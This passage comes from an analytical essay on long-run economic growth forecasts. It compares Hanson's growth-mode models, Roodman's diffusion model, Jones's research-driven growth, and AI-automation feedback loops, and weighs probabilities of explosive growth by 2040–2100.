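Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how many times output doubles before it and how much faster output grows after it. Each past growth mode then gives one sample forecast.

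Hanson estimates how fast the economy will double in the next era by dividing the current doubling time by a past speed-up. In the CES version, dividing 6.3 years by the 140-fold speed-up of industry over farming gives about 16 days. The three past speed-ups give doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this remarkably precise, but the version with four exponentials gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling every four years means growing about 19% a year, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

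The date depends on how he counts doublings. By 2000, output had doubled 9.2 times under the industrial mode, slightly more than the 8.9 doublings under hunting. If the industrial mode had lasted for only 8.9 doublings, the next mode would have arrived in 1996. He also tries counting a term's doublings only while it is the largest term. Farming led for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings. Industry takes the lead in 2020 in this version, and if it also leads for 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, its lead ends in about 2067.

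| Basis for the date | Four exponentials | CES version |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output in past economic modes | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Doublings of brain size | 2162 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the largest term in past economic modes | Not given | 2067 or 2075 |
| The same count, using brain size | Not given | 2120 |

In the CES version alone, changing the definition of a doubling moves the forecast by up to a century, from dates that have already passed to the 2060s and 2070s.

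The forecast also changed as Hanson revised the paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he expected it within a century, with a doubling time of weeks. In the December 2000 version, he gave the doubling time as "days, not years".

As a check, Hanson refitted both versions to data ending in 1900. The four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and De Long's figures show 37-fold growth. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that speeds are easier to estimate than dates.

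That conclusion seems too generous. Early in a gradual transition, the growth rate is weak evidence of where growth will level off. Hanson's CES estimates imply growth of about 1.1% a year in 1800 and 2.5% in 1900. With no ceiling, growth from the same starting point would have reached about 3% in 1900. Nineteenth-century output figures are hardly accurate enough to distinguish these cases, so it is surprising that fitting a model to them gives such a precise estimate of the ceiling.

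### Roodman's replication

Roodman later replicated the paper in *Revisiting Hanson's "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes"*. Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research institute Epoch AI, described the replication's main finding in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. He said Roodman traced one of Hanson's results to the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which had caused a problem in the optimizer, the program that searches for the best-fitting values.

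Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, which can hide small improvements in fit and make an optimizer stop before it reaches the best values. Besiroglu did not specify which result was affected. The eventual speed of the industrial mode would be especially prone to this error because the data constrain it only loosely. The forecast of a doubling time in weeks uses that speed both as its starting point and to calculate the latest speed-up. Replacing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years with the 15 years from the four exponentials would lengthen the next doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

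### What two transitions can support

The essay *Phase transitions and AGI* makes a much more cautious forecast from the same history. It ignores how fast each mode grew and uses only the number of doublings each lasted. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, and the essay estimates that the industrial mode has lasted about 10 so far.

Suppose that each doubling carries the same unknown chance of ending the current mode. Starting from a standard prior that assumes little about that chance, the two completed modes and the unfinished one give

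chance of at least n more doublings = (26.4 / (26.4 + n))²

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed. The chance of a transition within two doublings is 14%, as the essay reports. The same formula gives 29% within five doublings, which is about a century at 20 years each, and a median of 11 more doublings. The essay also gives a simpler estimate, in which the chance is fixed at about 10% per doubling and the median is 7.

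These numbers depend heavily on the assumed distribution. The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional extremely long modes. By the same method, the chance of a transition within five doublings falls from 29% to 10%, and the median rises to about 175 doublings. The essay rejects this version because so much growth is probably physically impossible, which is a sensible reason but one based on physics rather than the record of past transitions.

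One reader of the essay made a more basic objection, that calling the eras "phases" suggests a common process produced them, when the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution may have had little in common. If so, their average length has no bearing on what comes next. Karnofsky, writing in Cold Takes, similarly sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

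### The same history under both kinds of model

Because Hanson's transition is gradual, the Industrial Revolution is less of a break in his model than the word "mode" suggests. The table shows the growth rate in each version, calculated from his published estimates, alongside the growth implied by Roodman's preferred diffusion model and the recorded growth over the period that followed.

| Year | Four exponentials | CES version | Roodman's model | Recorded afterwards |
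|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1950 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 2000 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Hanson's figures after 1800 should be about 0.7 percentage points too high for this comparison, because De Long's series includes that much extra growth. With that adjustment, the four exponentials fit the record well from 1820 to the present, except during the postwar boom. Like Roodman's model, the CES version predicts that growth keeps accelerating after 2000, which did not happen. Its growth rate eventually approaches 12% a year.

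Output since 2000 offers a fairer test, since Hanson fitted his models before then. His sum of four exponentials implies that output would grow 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the CES version, which he preferred, implies 2.7-fold. Output doubled, or grew about 2.3-fold with De Long's adjustment. Roodman's model, fitted to his own series up to 2000, put the median explosion date at 2031, and a smooth curve that explodes then would grow nearly fivefold by 2019. Fitted to De Long's figures, the model put the explosion in 2022, which implies more than fortyfold growth by 2019. Nineteen years is a short test, but Hanson's models came much closer than Roodman's, and the sum of exponentials came closer than the CES version.

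Each version of Hanson's model of separate eras has eight parameters, twice as many as Roodman's hyperbolic model, which gives it more flexibility to fit the data. In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, a critic argued that eight parameters can fit long runs of fast or slow growth that a simpler model must treat as chance. The critic expected the hyperbolic model to do better if both were repeatedly fitted to history and used to predict the next hundred years, but nobody in the exchange ran this test. The essay's author thought that five parameters could be enough for a model of separate eras: one for the average length of a mode in doublings, two for the speed-up, one for yearly variation and one for the smoothness of transitions.

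The critic also suggested that histories simulated from Roodman's model would look about as much like a sum of exponentials as the real one. This is plausible, since large shocks to a compounding process can produce what looks like a sudden change of era. English data strengthened the case for a smooth acceleration. By one set of estimates, the economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, far faster than is typical of a farming society, and then by 2% a year until the early twentieth century. The essay's author, who had favoured a clear break in the seventeenth century, accepted these figures as evidence against it.

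Forecasts from models with separate eras are far more sensitive to guesses about deep prehistory than Roodman's forecast is. Moving the start of his series from 10,000 BCE to 1 million BCE brings his median explosion date forward by only six years. In Hanson's model, the shift from hunting to farming is one of only two economic speed-ups. *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that the hunting era may have begun around 200,000 BCE instead of 2 million BCE. If so, hunting output doubled about every 22,000 years, farming was a 25-fold speed-up instead of a 250-fold one, and the forecast for the next era's doubling time rises from nine days to three months.

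The eras lack the theoretical support that the hyperbolic equation gets from shared ideas. Hanson suggests that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes but knows of no simple set of equations that generates them. Hanson's model is a sum in which every mode is present from the beginning. Roodman notes that, taken literally, this means the processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become visible. Extrapolated backward, a term that doubled every 15 years and made up half of world output in 1903 would have been too small to feed one person in the early fifteenth century.

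### How much warning there would be

On a smooth hyperbolic curve with a scale effect of 0.55, growth takes about 12 years to rise from 10% a year to 30%. A transition between separate eras can come with much less warning. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by just 6% of its previous value in 2041, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

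*Phase transitions and AGI* estimates from the two past transitions that signs of a new growth mode appear less than half a doubling time in advance. Output now doubles about every 20 years, so the signs would appear less than a decade ahead. Their absence today would therefore be little evidence about whether a new mode will begin later this century.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked the historical record against Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year or, more generally, if a doubling in 4n years is complete before a doubling in n years begins. In De Long's data, output grew too fast to meet this definition only between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow because shorter and shorter doublings led up to it.

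The two exceptions come from the least reliable part of the record. The better-documented transition gave plenty of warning when measured in doublings rather than years. At modern speeds, a four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling could still leave governments only a few years to react.

### Why a series of modes can also reach infinity

Roodman points out that an endless series of Hanson's modes would reach infinity in a finite time, although each mode is exponential and so never does on its own. Suppose that every mode lasts for eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. If the next mode doubles output every 16 days, it lasts about four months. The one after that lasts about 20 hours, and the next about 8 minutes. All the later modes together add less than a day to the first four months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, as they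 do on a hyperbolic curve.

A series of separate growth eras implies a scale effect. In the CES version, output grew about 190-fold under farming, and the growth rate then rose 140-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the second number by the logarithm of the first gives a scale effect of about 0.94. Across all the economic modes in the sum of four exponentials, it is about 0.72. Both are higher than Roodman's 0.55. Evidence for separate eras is therefore not evidence against superexponential growth over the long run. It does make the timing of the next acceleration much harder to predict, because the growth rate can stay at one level for a long time.

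Hanson did not expect the series to continue forever. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years and went through twenty doublings, more than any economic mode so far, it would last only forty years. He thought growth would then reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. Cold Takes describes this as broadly the same forecast as Roodman's, with a delay that could last into the twenty-second century.

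Growth within an era can also be linear. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that these amounts became larger in about 1650, 1830 and 1930. A gain of one unit a year is 2% growth when productivity is 50, but only 1% when it is 100. Under this model, percentage growth in productivity therefore falls throughout each era, and it can rise only if another break increases the yearly gain.

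## Accounting for the slowdown since 1960

World output grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s, faster than in any earlier period in Roodman's series, and by 3.6% a year in the 2010s. Population growth fell from about 2% a year to 1.1% between the same two decades. World output is population multiplied by output per person, so slower population growth directly accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4-point fall.

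It is harder to explain why growth did not speed up. GWP doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019, which should have roughly tripled the growth rate, given a scale effect (B) of 0.55.

The richest economies stopped accelerating long before 1960. Davidson notes that output per person in the countries with the most advanced technology has grown by about 2% a year since around 1900. The world's growth rate kept rising for another sixty years, largely because population growth was still increasing in poorer countries and some of them were catching up with richer ones.

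### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In a typical demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later. Population grows unusually fast in between, and then its growth slows. Population growth has been slowing in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965 and in low-income countries since 1990, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). In the late 2010s, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, which is below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population stable.

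According to Davidson, the loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas broke around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they became richer.

The break matters because a growing population had been making up for ideas getting harder to find. If population stays fixed, the research equation that produced accelerating growth in Kremer's model produces slowing growth.

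Investment in machines cannot make up for the missing people. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Davidson concludes that capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns.

### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth model describes an economy in which this loop has broken. The name means that the model explains technological progress as the result of research but takes population growth as given. Its central equation is the one Kremer borrowed, with researchers in place of the whole population. Leaving out a constant, it is

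growth rate of technology = R^λ / A^θ

R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and θ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows λ times as fast as the number of researchers, and the bottom grows θ times as fast as technology. Steady growth therefore requires

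growth rate of technology = (λ/θ) × growth rate of researchers

The economy moves towards this rate. If technology grows faster, A^θ outpaces R^λ and progress slows, and if it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The hyperbolic equation has no such stable rate.

The share of people who work in research cannot rise forever, so the number of researchers must eventually grow at the same rate as the population. With Jones's value of 1/3 for λ/θ and population growth of 1% a year, income per person would then grow by only about 0.3% a year in the long run.

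American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones attributes most of the difference to changes that cannot continue indefinitely:

| Source of growth in US income per person since 1950 | Percentage points per year | Why it must end |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only so much of their lives in school |
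| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | No further gain once their use is ideal |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Need not end |

This helps to answer Roodman's objection that population growth in the United States has fallen a long way since the 1820s without slowing the growth of income per person. Other sources of growth may have made up the difference. But it would be quite a coincidence for several temporary sources to keep adding up to about 2% for so long, and the accounting does not explain it. The accounting is also rough, because Jones assumed the value of 1/3 and attributed to research whatever growth remained after subtracting the other sources.

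The speed of the eventual slowdown depends on θ. Jones estimates that θ is about 3 for the American economy. If the share of people doing research stopped rising, growth in technology would take about 14 years to fall from 2% to 1.5%, halfway to its long-run rate of 1%. With a θ of 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, the same fall would take about 200 years.

### A pause or a permanent change

The slowdown may be a pause in a long acceleration. Growth also fell far below Roodman's curve in the first millennium CE and later recovered. If growth returned to the curve now, it would pass 30% a year in the early 2040s. If it only resumed accelerating from its recent rate, it would pass 30% about twenty years later.

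But the comparison with the first millennium is weak. GWP rose by only about half in those thousand years, so a model in which growth depends on size would predict little acceleration. It would predict more since 1960, because GWP has doubled three times. The current slowdown also has a known cause, which shows no sign of reversing.

The other reading is that the demographic transition permanently changed how growth works. If so, Roodman's equation may describe the past quite well but be irrelevant to the future, because it was fitted mostly to data from a time when more output led to more people. On this reading, growth should stay near its present rate for a while and then slow.

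Data on research employment give some support for a slowdown. In the United States, research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% from 2003 to 2018. Across the rich countries of the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. In Jones's model, a lasting fall of this size would reduce long-run growth by about a third. However, with China and Russia included, the rate fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%.

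A shrinking population would have a more drastic effect. If the number of researchers falls by a fixed percentage each year, technology in Jones's model approaches a ceiling. For example, suppose technology is growing by 1% a year, θ is 3, λ is 1 and the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year. Technology would level off at 7^(1/3), or about 1.9, times its present level.

This limit could be a long way off. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and many talented people in China, India and elsewhere have never had the chance to do research. Jones calculates that seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by about 91%. Spread over a century or more, this gain could offset part of the slowdown.

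Experts who forecast growth to 2100 mostly expect something close to the present rate. In a survey that Davidson cites, their average forecast for growth in world output per person was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. These answers are weaker evidence against explosive growth than they seem, because the experts saw growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer acceleration, and were not asked about explosive growth.

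The view that the change is permanent explains the evidence better, because it accounts for both the steady growth at the frontier and the later slowdown in the world as a whole. But it assumes that only people can do research.

### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson argues that sufficiently advanced AI would make that assumption false. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, an economy could spend extra output on building more of them. Those systems would produce more ideas, which would raise output and allow more systems to be built. Earlier machines did not have this effect because they replaced people in production but not in most research.

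*Explosive growth from AI automation* works out when this loop would make growth accelerate. Let K be all the machines in the economy, including the computers that run AI workers. If AI can do every job, output is

Y = A·K^a

Suppose that output rises by 1% and that people reinvest fixed shares of it. K eventually rises by 1% as well, which adds a% to output. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually improves technology by λ/θ percent and adds the same percentage to output. If these two effects add up to more than the original 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one before. The condition is

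a + λ/θ > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/θ at about 0.32, so the condition for explosive growth, a + λ/θ > 1, holds when a is above about 0.68. If doubling the number of machines and AI workers doubles output, a is 1 and the sum is 1.32. In today's economy, where machines cannot replace most workers, a is only about 0.3 to 0.4 and the sum is well below 1. The estimates are therefore consistent with steady growth now and explosive growth once AI can replace labour.

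Growth might become explosive even without better technology. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that output would grow by more than 30% a year if an AI worker cost $15,000 to build and the economy saved at least 20% of its output. The $15,000 comes from dividing an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs by the price of computing hardware. This calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If an AI worker cost $150,000, the economy would have to save all its output to grow that fast.

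A review by Trammell and Korinek finds that models' predictions are most consistent about the effects of automating production. Growth would rise dramatically if machines could build more machines without people, but automating research alone might not be enough.

All of these results depend on AI that can replace labour. Historical growth data cannot be used to predict when such AI will arrive, because GWP up to 2019 would be the same whether it arrived in 2030, in 2080 or never. If the demographic transition ended the old acceleration and AI starts a new one, Roodman's date of 2047 could be right only by coincidence.

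The long record is still evidence that a loop of this kind can make growth accelerate, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a new one would run. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, while a company with enough hardware can copy a trained AI system almost at once. So a scale effect estimated from human history may not apply to an economy of AI workers.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

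Many economists doubt that AI would speed up growth so much, because people would still have to do some of the work. As some tasks become cheaper, those that improve slowly make up more of the economy. Mechanisation, for example, made food so cheap that farming now accounts for only a few percent of output in rich countries, and further improvements in farming barely affect total output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks weak links. In their model, production requires every task, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how good a substitute it is. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

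(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At the preferred value of σ, even unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. But the gain is very sensitive to σ, and it becomes infinite when σ is 1.

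Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as automation spreads through both production and research. The slow simulation continues the trend in American business since 1950, with machines improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

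Whether growth explodes depends largely on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. If machines can eventually do every task, an approximate formula in the paper implies that growth explodes when they take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. The slow simulation uses 1.7% and the fast one 4%. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. An error of a tenth of a percentage point could move the slow case across the threshold. Even then, growth would accelerate gradually, so the model's prediction of modest growth over the next few decades is more reliable than its long-run prediction.

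Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI may well accelerate growth but expects weak links to delay the largest gains. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) similarly argues that electricity, antibiotics and the internet may all have been needed just to keep American growth at 2%.

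Those technologies each replaced people at some tasks, however, and the case for explosive growth concerns AI that can replace them at nearly all. Once machines can do everything, including physical work, no human task remains to limit growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Growth forecasts also depend on how soon automation is expected. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) discusses another draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than the paper assumes.

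The weak-links argument is therefore convincing for a period in which AI does most cognitive work but people still do much of the rest. It gives little reason to expect slow growth after that period, and it provides no way to estimate how long the period will last.

### Physical and regulatory delay

Even an economy without human bottlenecks would still need time to build equipment and infrastructure. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output about 700-fold, which would mean replacing most of both several times over. Some research also takes a fixed amount of time. For example, adding AI researchers would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Limited land and energy could slow growth further.

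People may also choose to slow growth. Workers and owners whose skills or equipment become worthless have good reason to resist, and governments already struggle with job losses at ordinary rates of growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* treats regulation as a serious possible obstacle but argues that it probably could not prevent explosive growth permanently. Restrictions would probably have to be lasting and global, despite strong incentives to break them and the falling cost of training AI. The paper also objects that critics who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

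These replies are stronger against the claim that explosive growth is impossible than against the claim that it will come late. Preventing it forever might take a worldwide agreement, but slow construction permits, safety rules and lawsuits in the largest economies could postpone it by years. Such delays matter a great deal to a forecast for the next two or three decades.

### Feedback within AI research

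Several recent models cover a narrower loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. This loop could begin before AI can replace workers in the rest of the economy.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether better software could keep AI progress accelerating without more computers or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI both to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and to do more research with the same computing power. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, because the tasks left to people hold up the work if AI only becomes more efficient, and the same computers have to cover more tasks if it only becomes more capable.

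Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. For efficiency, a return of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles the amount of AI research that the same computers can do. The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Progress accelerates in 49% of simulations that sample the uncertain inputs. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training AI and running experiments, so it may be too optimistic.

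Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, below that threshold but rising. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. An acceleration in AI research could then have little effect on GWP for some time.

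Hardware could strengthen the feedback. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and about 80% for the production of more chips. These are judgements that assume AI has already automated the relevant work.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to the whole economy. In their model, progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, a simple simulation reaches infinite output within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth is only 2.5% half a century from now. The difference comes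 mostly from assumptions about how fast automation spreads and how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. Neither simulation bases these assumptions on the long-run record of GWP.

Long-run growth figures do not yet show an acceleration. In 2026 Jones still put American growth at roughly 2% a year, the same as for the past 150 years. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, productivity in American business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. World growth seems to have slowed since 2019, to about 2.6% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, income per person is already growing at more than twice the actual American rate, and actual growth would have to triple within four years to match the simulation's rate for 2030.

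## Arriving at a probability of early takeoff

The diffusion model gives a 90% chance that growth will pass 30% a year by 2065. Economists who forecast growth to 2100 from twentieth-century data put the chance close to zero. Someone planning a pension system or a power grid needs one probability for a defined event by a defined date, and it has to allow for the chance that any given model is wrong. The event here is the first year of explosive growth.

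### From a model's probability to a forecaster's

The diffusion model puts the chance of an explosion by 2100 at 99.9%, on the condition that growth follows its equation. To remove the condition, a forecaster has to consider other models and average their answers:

chance of takeoff = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + w₃·p₃

Each p is the chance of takeoff under one model. Each w is that model's weight, the probability that it is the right guide to future growth, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives the diffusion model a weight of 20% and gives the rest to steady growth, under which takeoff never happens. The chance of takeoff by 2100 is 99.9% under the diffusion model, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 99.9%, or about 20%. Knowing the diffusion model's coefficients exactly would leave that figure at about 20%, because the other 80% comes from doubt about whether the model's equation is the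 right one.

Roodman argues that forecasters need not blend different views formally, and that the friction between them is often more useful. That is sensible advice for thinking about the problem, but writing down the weight given to each view lets other people see it and disagree.

### Forecasts fitted to modern data

Economists often need growth forecasts to 2100 to estimate the cost of climate change. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, used income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They smoothed out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years. They then split each country's income into a global level, which follows the average of the rich countries, and the country's gap from that level, which tends to shrink very slowly. In the model, growth in the global level can drift for decades but always tends back towards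 a fixed average of about 1.9% a year.

Müller, Stock and Watson's central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-thirds chance that the rate falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. In the published version of their paper, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), they call the uncertainty "very wide". For most purposes it is, since that range implies incomes between three and nineteen times today's level by the end of the forecast.

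This range depends mainly on how far the global growth rate can drift. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data barely constrain that drift, so they had to use judgement and start from an assumed distribution. Shifting the distribution down by half narrows the range to 1.5–2.9%, and shifting it up by half widens it to 0.7–3.1%. Takeoff growth is far outside all of these ranges. At their central estimate, the drift has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which puts growth of 30% about 25 standard deviations above the average.

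Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, compared a statistical forecast with the expert survey that Davidson cites. They report median growth in world output per person of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Forecasts for single countries can be narrower. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* describes one for American GDP with a median of 1.5% a year and a 68% range of 0.7% to 2.3%.

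These statistical models exclude takeoff by assumption. Davidson points out that their forecasts would approach a constant long-run average growth rate even if the models were fitted to data in which growth was plainly accelerating. The assumption is reasonable for data that start in 1900 but, as with the Solow model, it is not evidence that growth will stay steady.

The survey is better evidence, since the experts could allow for a break in the trend if they expected one. But it is weaker evidence against takeoff than its standard deviation suggests, because the answers concern average growth over ninety years, and a late takeoff would raise that average only modestly. If output per person grew by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the next ten years, average growth from 2010 would be 4.8% a year. That is about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and a normal distribution puts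 the probability of an average that high at a little under 1%.

The bell curve is unreliable this far from its centre. According to Christensen (2015), the highest percentile in the questionnaire was the 90th, so the experts' low answers are strictly compatible with up to about a 9% chance of explosive growth. Davidson thinks they probably meant less than 1%. The experts also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average.

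### Starting from recent growth

The diffusion model forecasts an early takeoff partly because it starts from growth of 7.1% a year, about twice the actual rate. Davidson built an alternative, the growth multiplier model, which keeps the idea that growth changes as output rises but starts from the growth rate of recent decades. It works in four steps:

1. Divide history into periods in which GWP rose by 60%.
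2. Divide each period's average growth rate by that of the period before. These ratios are the growth multipliers.
3. Draw one past multiplier at random, favouring recent ones, and multiply the latest growth rate by it.
4. Work out how long GWP takes to rise by another 60% at the new rate, then draw again.

For example, if growth is 3.5% and the draw is 1.2, growth rises to 4.2%, and the next period lasts about 11 years. Historically, growth has risen by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. The table compares the dates by which each model reaches a given chance of explosive growth:

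| Chance of explosive growth | Diffusion model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | Never |

The median takeoff date moves fifty years later, but the date by which takeoff has a 10% chance hardly changes, because a few large multipliers in a row can still produce an early takeoff. Most of the delay comes from starting at the recent growth rate. Giving extra weight to recent data adds only about ten years.

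The growth multiplier model also gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens, because each multiplier drawn goes back into the pool as if it were a new observation, so a run of slowdowns makes further slowdowns more likely. If the model draws only from historical data, the 15% falls to zero, while the median moves by just three years, to 2090. Davidson considers the diffusion model's dates too early and the growth multiplier model's dates somewhat too late, since growth might partly return to its longer trend.

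He also refitted both models to shorter stretches of history:

| Data used | Diffusion model, median | Growth multiplier, 10% chance | Growth multiplier, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| From 1 CE | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| From 1000 | 2091 | 2037 | 2082 |
| From 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
| From 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1600 only | 2951 | 2054 | 2166 |

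The diffusion model's early date depends on the contrast between slow ancient growth and fast modern growth. Without the data before 1000 CE, its median is almost half a century later. With data from 1800 only, its scale effect (B) is 0.03, which implies nearly exponential growth. Davidson warns that the diffusion model fits poorly when the series starts in 1300 or later, so those dates could easily shift by decades. Even so, the choice of method and period moves the median by far more than the eight-year standard error Roodman calculated for his preferred version.

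### A worked mixture

The following calculation is an illustration of how the average works, with weights chosen to show a range of opinions. It uses three models.

Interpolating between the diffusion model's percentiles above gives a 35% chance of explosive growth by 2040 and about 85% by 2060. By 2100 it is practically certain. These forecasts start in 2019, and restarting them from 2026 would lower the first two figures somewhat.

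The essay *Phase transitions and AGI* gives a formula for the chance that the present era, in Hanson's model of separate growth eras, ends within a given number of doublings of output. If output doubles every 20 years from 2026, the formula gives a 5% chance by 2040 (0.7 doublings), 12% by 2060 (1.7 doublings) and 23% by 2100 (3.7 doublings). Treating these as chances of takeoff assumes that any new era would pass 30% annual growth almost immediately, which is generous, because one of Hanson's own estimates for the next era is only 19% a year.

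Under steady growth, the chance is zero at every date. The same goes for slowing growth, so the third weight covers both.

| Weight on diffusion / growth eras / steady growth | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 5% | 12% | 17% |
| One third each | 13% | 32% | 41% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 22% | 53% | 65% |

The probability of early takeoff depends much more on the model weights than on the random shocks or the precision of the fit. Adding parameter uncertainty to the diffusion model lowers its chance of infinite output by 2060 from 96% to 86%. If that model has a weight of one third, this lowers the mixture's probability by about three percentage points, whereas changing the weights from those in the second row of the table to those in the last moves it by 41 points. Parameter uncertainty matters more for 2040, where it raises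 the diffusion model's chance of infinite output from 8% to 22%, but this raises the probability in an equally weighted mixture by only about five points.

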